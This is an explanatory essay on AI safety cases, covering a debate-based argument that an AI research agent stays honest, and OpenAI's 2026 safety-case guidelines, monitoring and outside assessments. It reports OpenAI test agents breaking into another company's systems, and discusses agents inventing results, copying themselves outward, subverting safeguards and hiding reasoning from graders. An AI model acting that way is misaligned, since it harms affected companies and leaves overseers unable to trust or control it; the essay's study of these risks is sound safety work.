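Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, works through an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. An AI company uses an AI agent for its own research, and the agent is capable of sabotaging the work, for instance by inventing results. The company trains it through debate to be honest. The argument that it won't do serious harm has four claims. For most of them, UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, an agenda of open research problems, describes what is missing:

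| Claim | Main support | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Its results in training, and a guarantee that training explored enough strategies | Nobody can yet tell reliably whether training has come close enough to an equilibrium |
| An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest | A debate theorem | The theorem allows dishonesty in a small share of cases |
| The agent won't become much less honest in use | Training that continues during deployment | This limits the average error, and a single bad error can still occur |
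| The setting can tolerate some errors | The kind of work the agent does and the limits on its actions | Nobody has a general way to restrict what the agent does in the remaining cases |

Only the second claim rests mainly on a theorem about honesty, and that theorem applies only if the first claim is true. The third claim rests on a no-regret guarantee, which becomes strong only over many rounds. The fourth claim must cover whatever the others don't.

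For example, suppose the agent is dishonest in one task out of 1,000 and carries out 10,000 tasks. The company should expect about ten dishonest results. Those ten may do little damage if its staff repeat every important experiment, but even one would be too many if a single action could let the agent copy itself to an outside computer. The same error rate can therefore support a safety case for one job and not for another.

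The four claims also depend on one another, and doubt about any of them weakens the conclusion. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. Buhl presents the argument as a sketch that would become compelling only if researchers solved the open problems.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those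 for aircraft or nuclear plants. So it wants to make the documentation compulsory now, even if it falls short of a full safety case.

OpenAI's guidelines, which cover training but not later use, mostly concern practical safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several, including stronger barriers around the computers used for training, live monitoring of the agents, and records that nobody can alter afterwards. The automated graders that score a model shouldn't see its written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert, the run should pause automatically.

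These measures rely on the observed behaviour of the model and its safeguards, and on the assumption that both will keep working as the model becomes more capable. None of them uses a theorem about the model's honesty.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process that the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but objects that they get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

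- training did not reward the models for subverting safeguards;
- demanding tests do not lead them to do it;
- they have not tried it while working inside the company;
- if they reasoned about doing it, people could detect that reasoning.

The last claim affects how much the second and third are worth. A record that shows no attempts is good evidence only if a model could not have hidden one. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence for them, which they never have to do with a written proof.

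Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later suggested an industry-wide rule that a company must show it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set level of capability (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
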